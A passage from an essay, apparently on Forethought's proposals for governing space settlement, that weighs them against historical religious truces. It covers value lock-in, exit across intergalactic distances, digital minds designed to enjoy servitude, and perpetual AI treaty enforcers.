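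Truces have sometimes grown into an overlapping consensus as people's beliefs slowly changed. If Dai is right about AI-assisted faith, beliefs would also stop changing in this way, and waiting would be less likely to produce a consensus. Very long lives could have a similar effect, because the people who made the truce might still be in charge a thousand years later.

However, stable values could also help a group keep its promises. The peace of 1555 weakened as the generation that had known war died out, and the Edict of Nantes depended on later kings, whom Henry IV could not bind. A group that sincerely valued the settlement, and whose values stayed fixed, would be a safer partner than a dynasty. But fixed beliefs also make it harder to win over people who do not already accept toleration.

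### Leaving across vast distances

Distance weakens any settlement that relies on exit to protect internal minorities, because it makes leaving much harder. A Lutheran in a Catholic bishopric could often reach friendly territory within a few days. A dissident in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, would arrive back no sooner than about 2.5 million years after leaving. As the universe expands, many galaxies that are reachable today will become unreachable.

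A digital person could travel as a signal. The journey would take few resources, but someone honest would have to send the signal, and someone at the other end would have to be willing to run the mind. The cases of Mormon wives and Hutterites show that a real chance to leave also requires knowledge, means and a place to go. Rulers of an isolated system could deny people all of these without physical barriers.

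Dividing each galaxy among several moral views, rather than giving each view a whole galaxy, could give dissenters somewhere nearby to go. The nearest alternative may be only a few light years away, as in the German patchwork of small states. Mixing views like this would give up some of the advantages of separation, including freedom from offensive neighbours, and could create more borders to quarrel over. An enforcer on board could also guarantee a place of refuge inside every system, though Forethought does not propose one.

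### Minds made to approve

Moorhouse and MacAskill warn in their essay for Forethought that people could design digital minds that never complain about servitude and even enjoy it. They think this might still be wrong. Moral progress on other issues has happened partly because the victims organised and spoke up, which such minds would never do.

If a colony's servants were content, a settlement would be easier to keep and much easier to abuse. Fugitives such as Anthony Burns brought slavery to the attention of people in Boston, and the Salzburg Protestants sent delegates to Regensburg and Berlin. Contented servants would neither flee nor petition. Mill's test for intervention was whether the sufferers asked for help, so under it outsiders would have no grounds to intervene. A right to leave would not help either, since nobody would want to use it.

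Vitoria argued that people had no right to offer themselves for human sacrifice, whatever they believed. A rule for designed minds would need a similar judgment about what counts as mistreating a willing being, and also about which beings have moral status at all. In abortion cases, judges at the European Court of Human Rights disagreed about moral status and mostly left the question to each state. A galactic treaty that did the same would let each owner decide whether his servants had moral status, so even perfectly enforceable bans on slavery and torture could protect almost nobody.

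### Enforcement that never lapses

Every earlier settlement depended on enforcers who could tire or change sides. Northern voters gave up on Reconstruction within about twelve years, and Sweden became too weak to guarantee the German peace. An AI enforcer would not face elections or have to fund wars elsewhere. If it worked as Forethought hopes, a settlement would be easier to trust, and a weak group could safely disarm, which the Huguenots never could.

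A perfectly enforced settlement would also be harder to write, because the parties would have to live with their mistakes. The treaty of 1648 excluded every faith except three. In 1861 Congress approved an amendment protecting slavery from federal interference forever, and it failed partly because war came first. With a perfect enforcer, either rule might still be in force. Strasbourg's protection for gay people grew because judges could reinterpret an old text, and the enforcer's designers would have to decide in advance how much reinterpretation to allow.

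Forethought suggests that the watchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect each other, but this would end protection against cruelty within a galaxy just when outsiders could no longer restore it. It seems safer to put a time limit on the first rules than to let protection expire at the end. Forethought gives the example of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which governments created under interim agreements. Talks on permanent terms began five years later and took another four. The temporary start helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiators could also adopt interim rules for space, provided that no probe had already left that could outrun a later correction.
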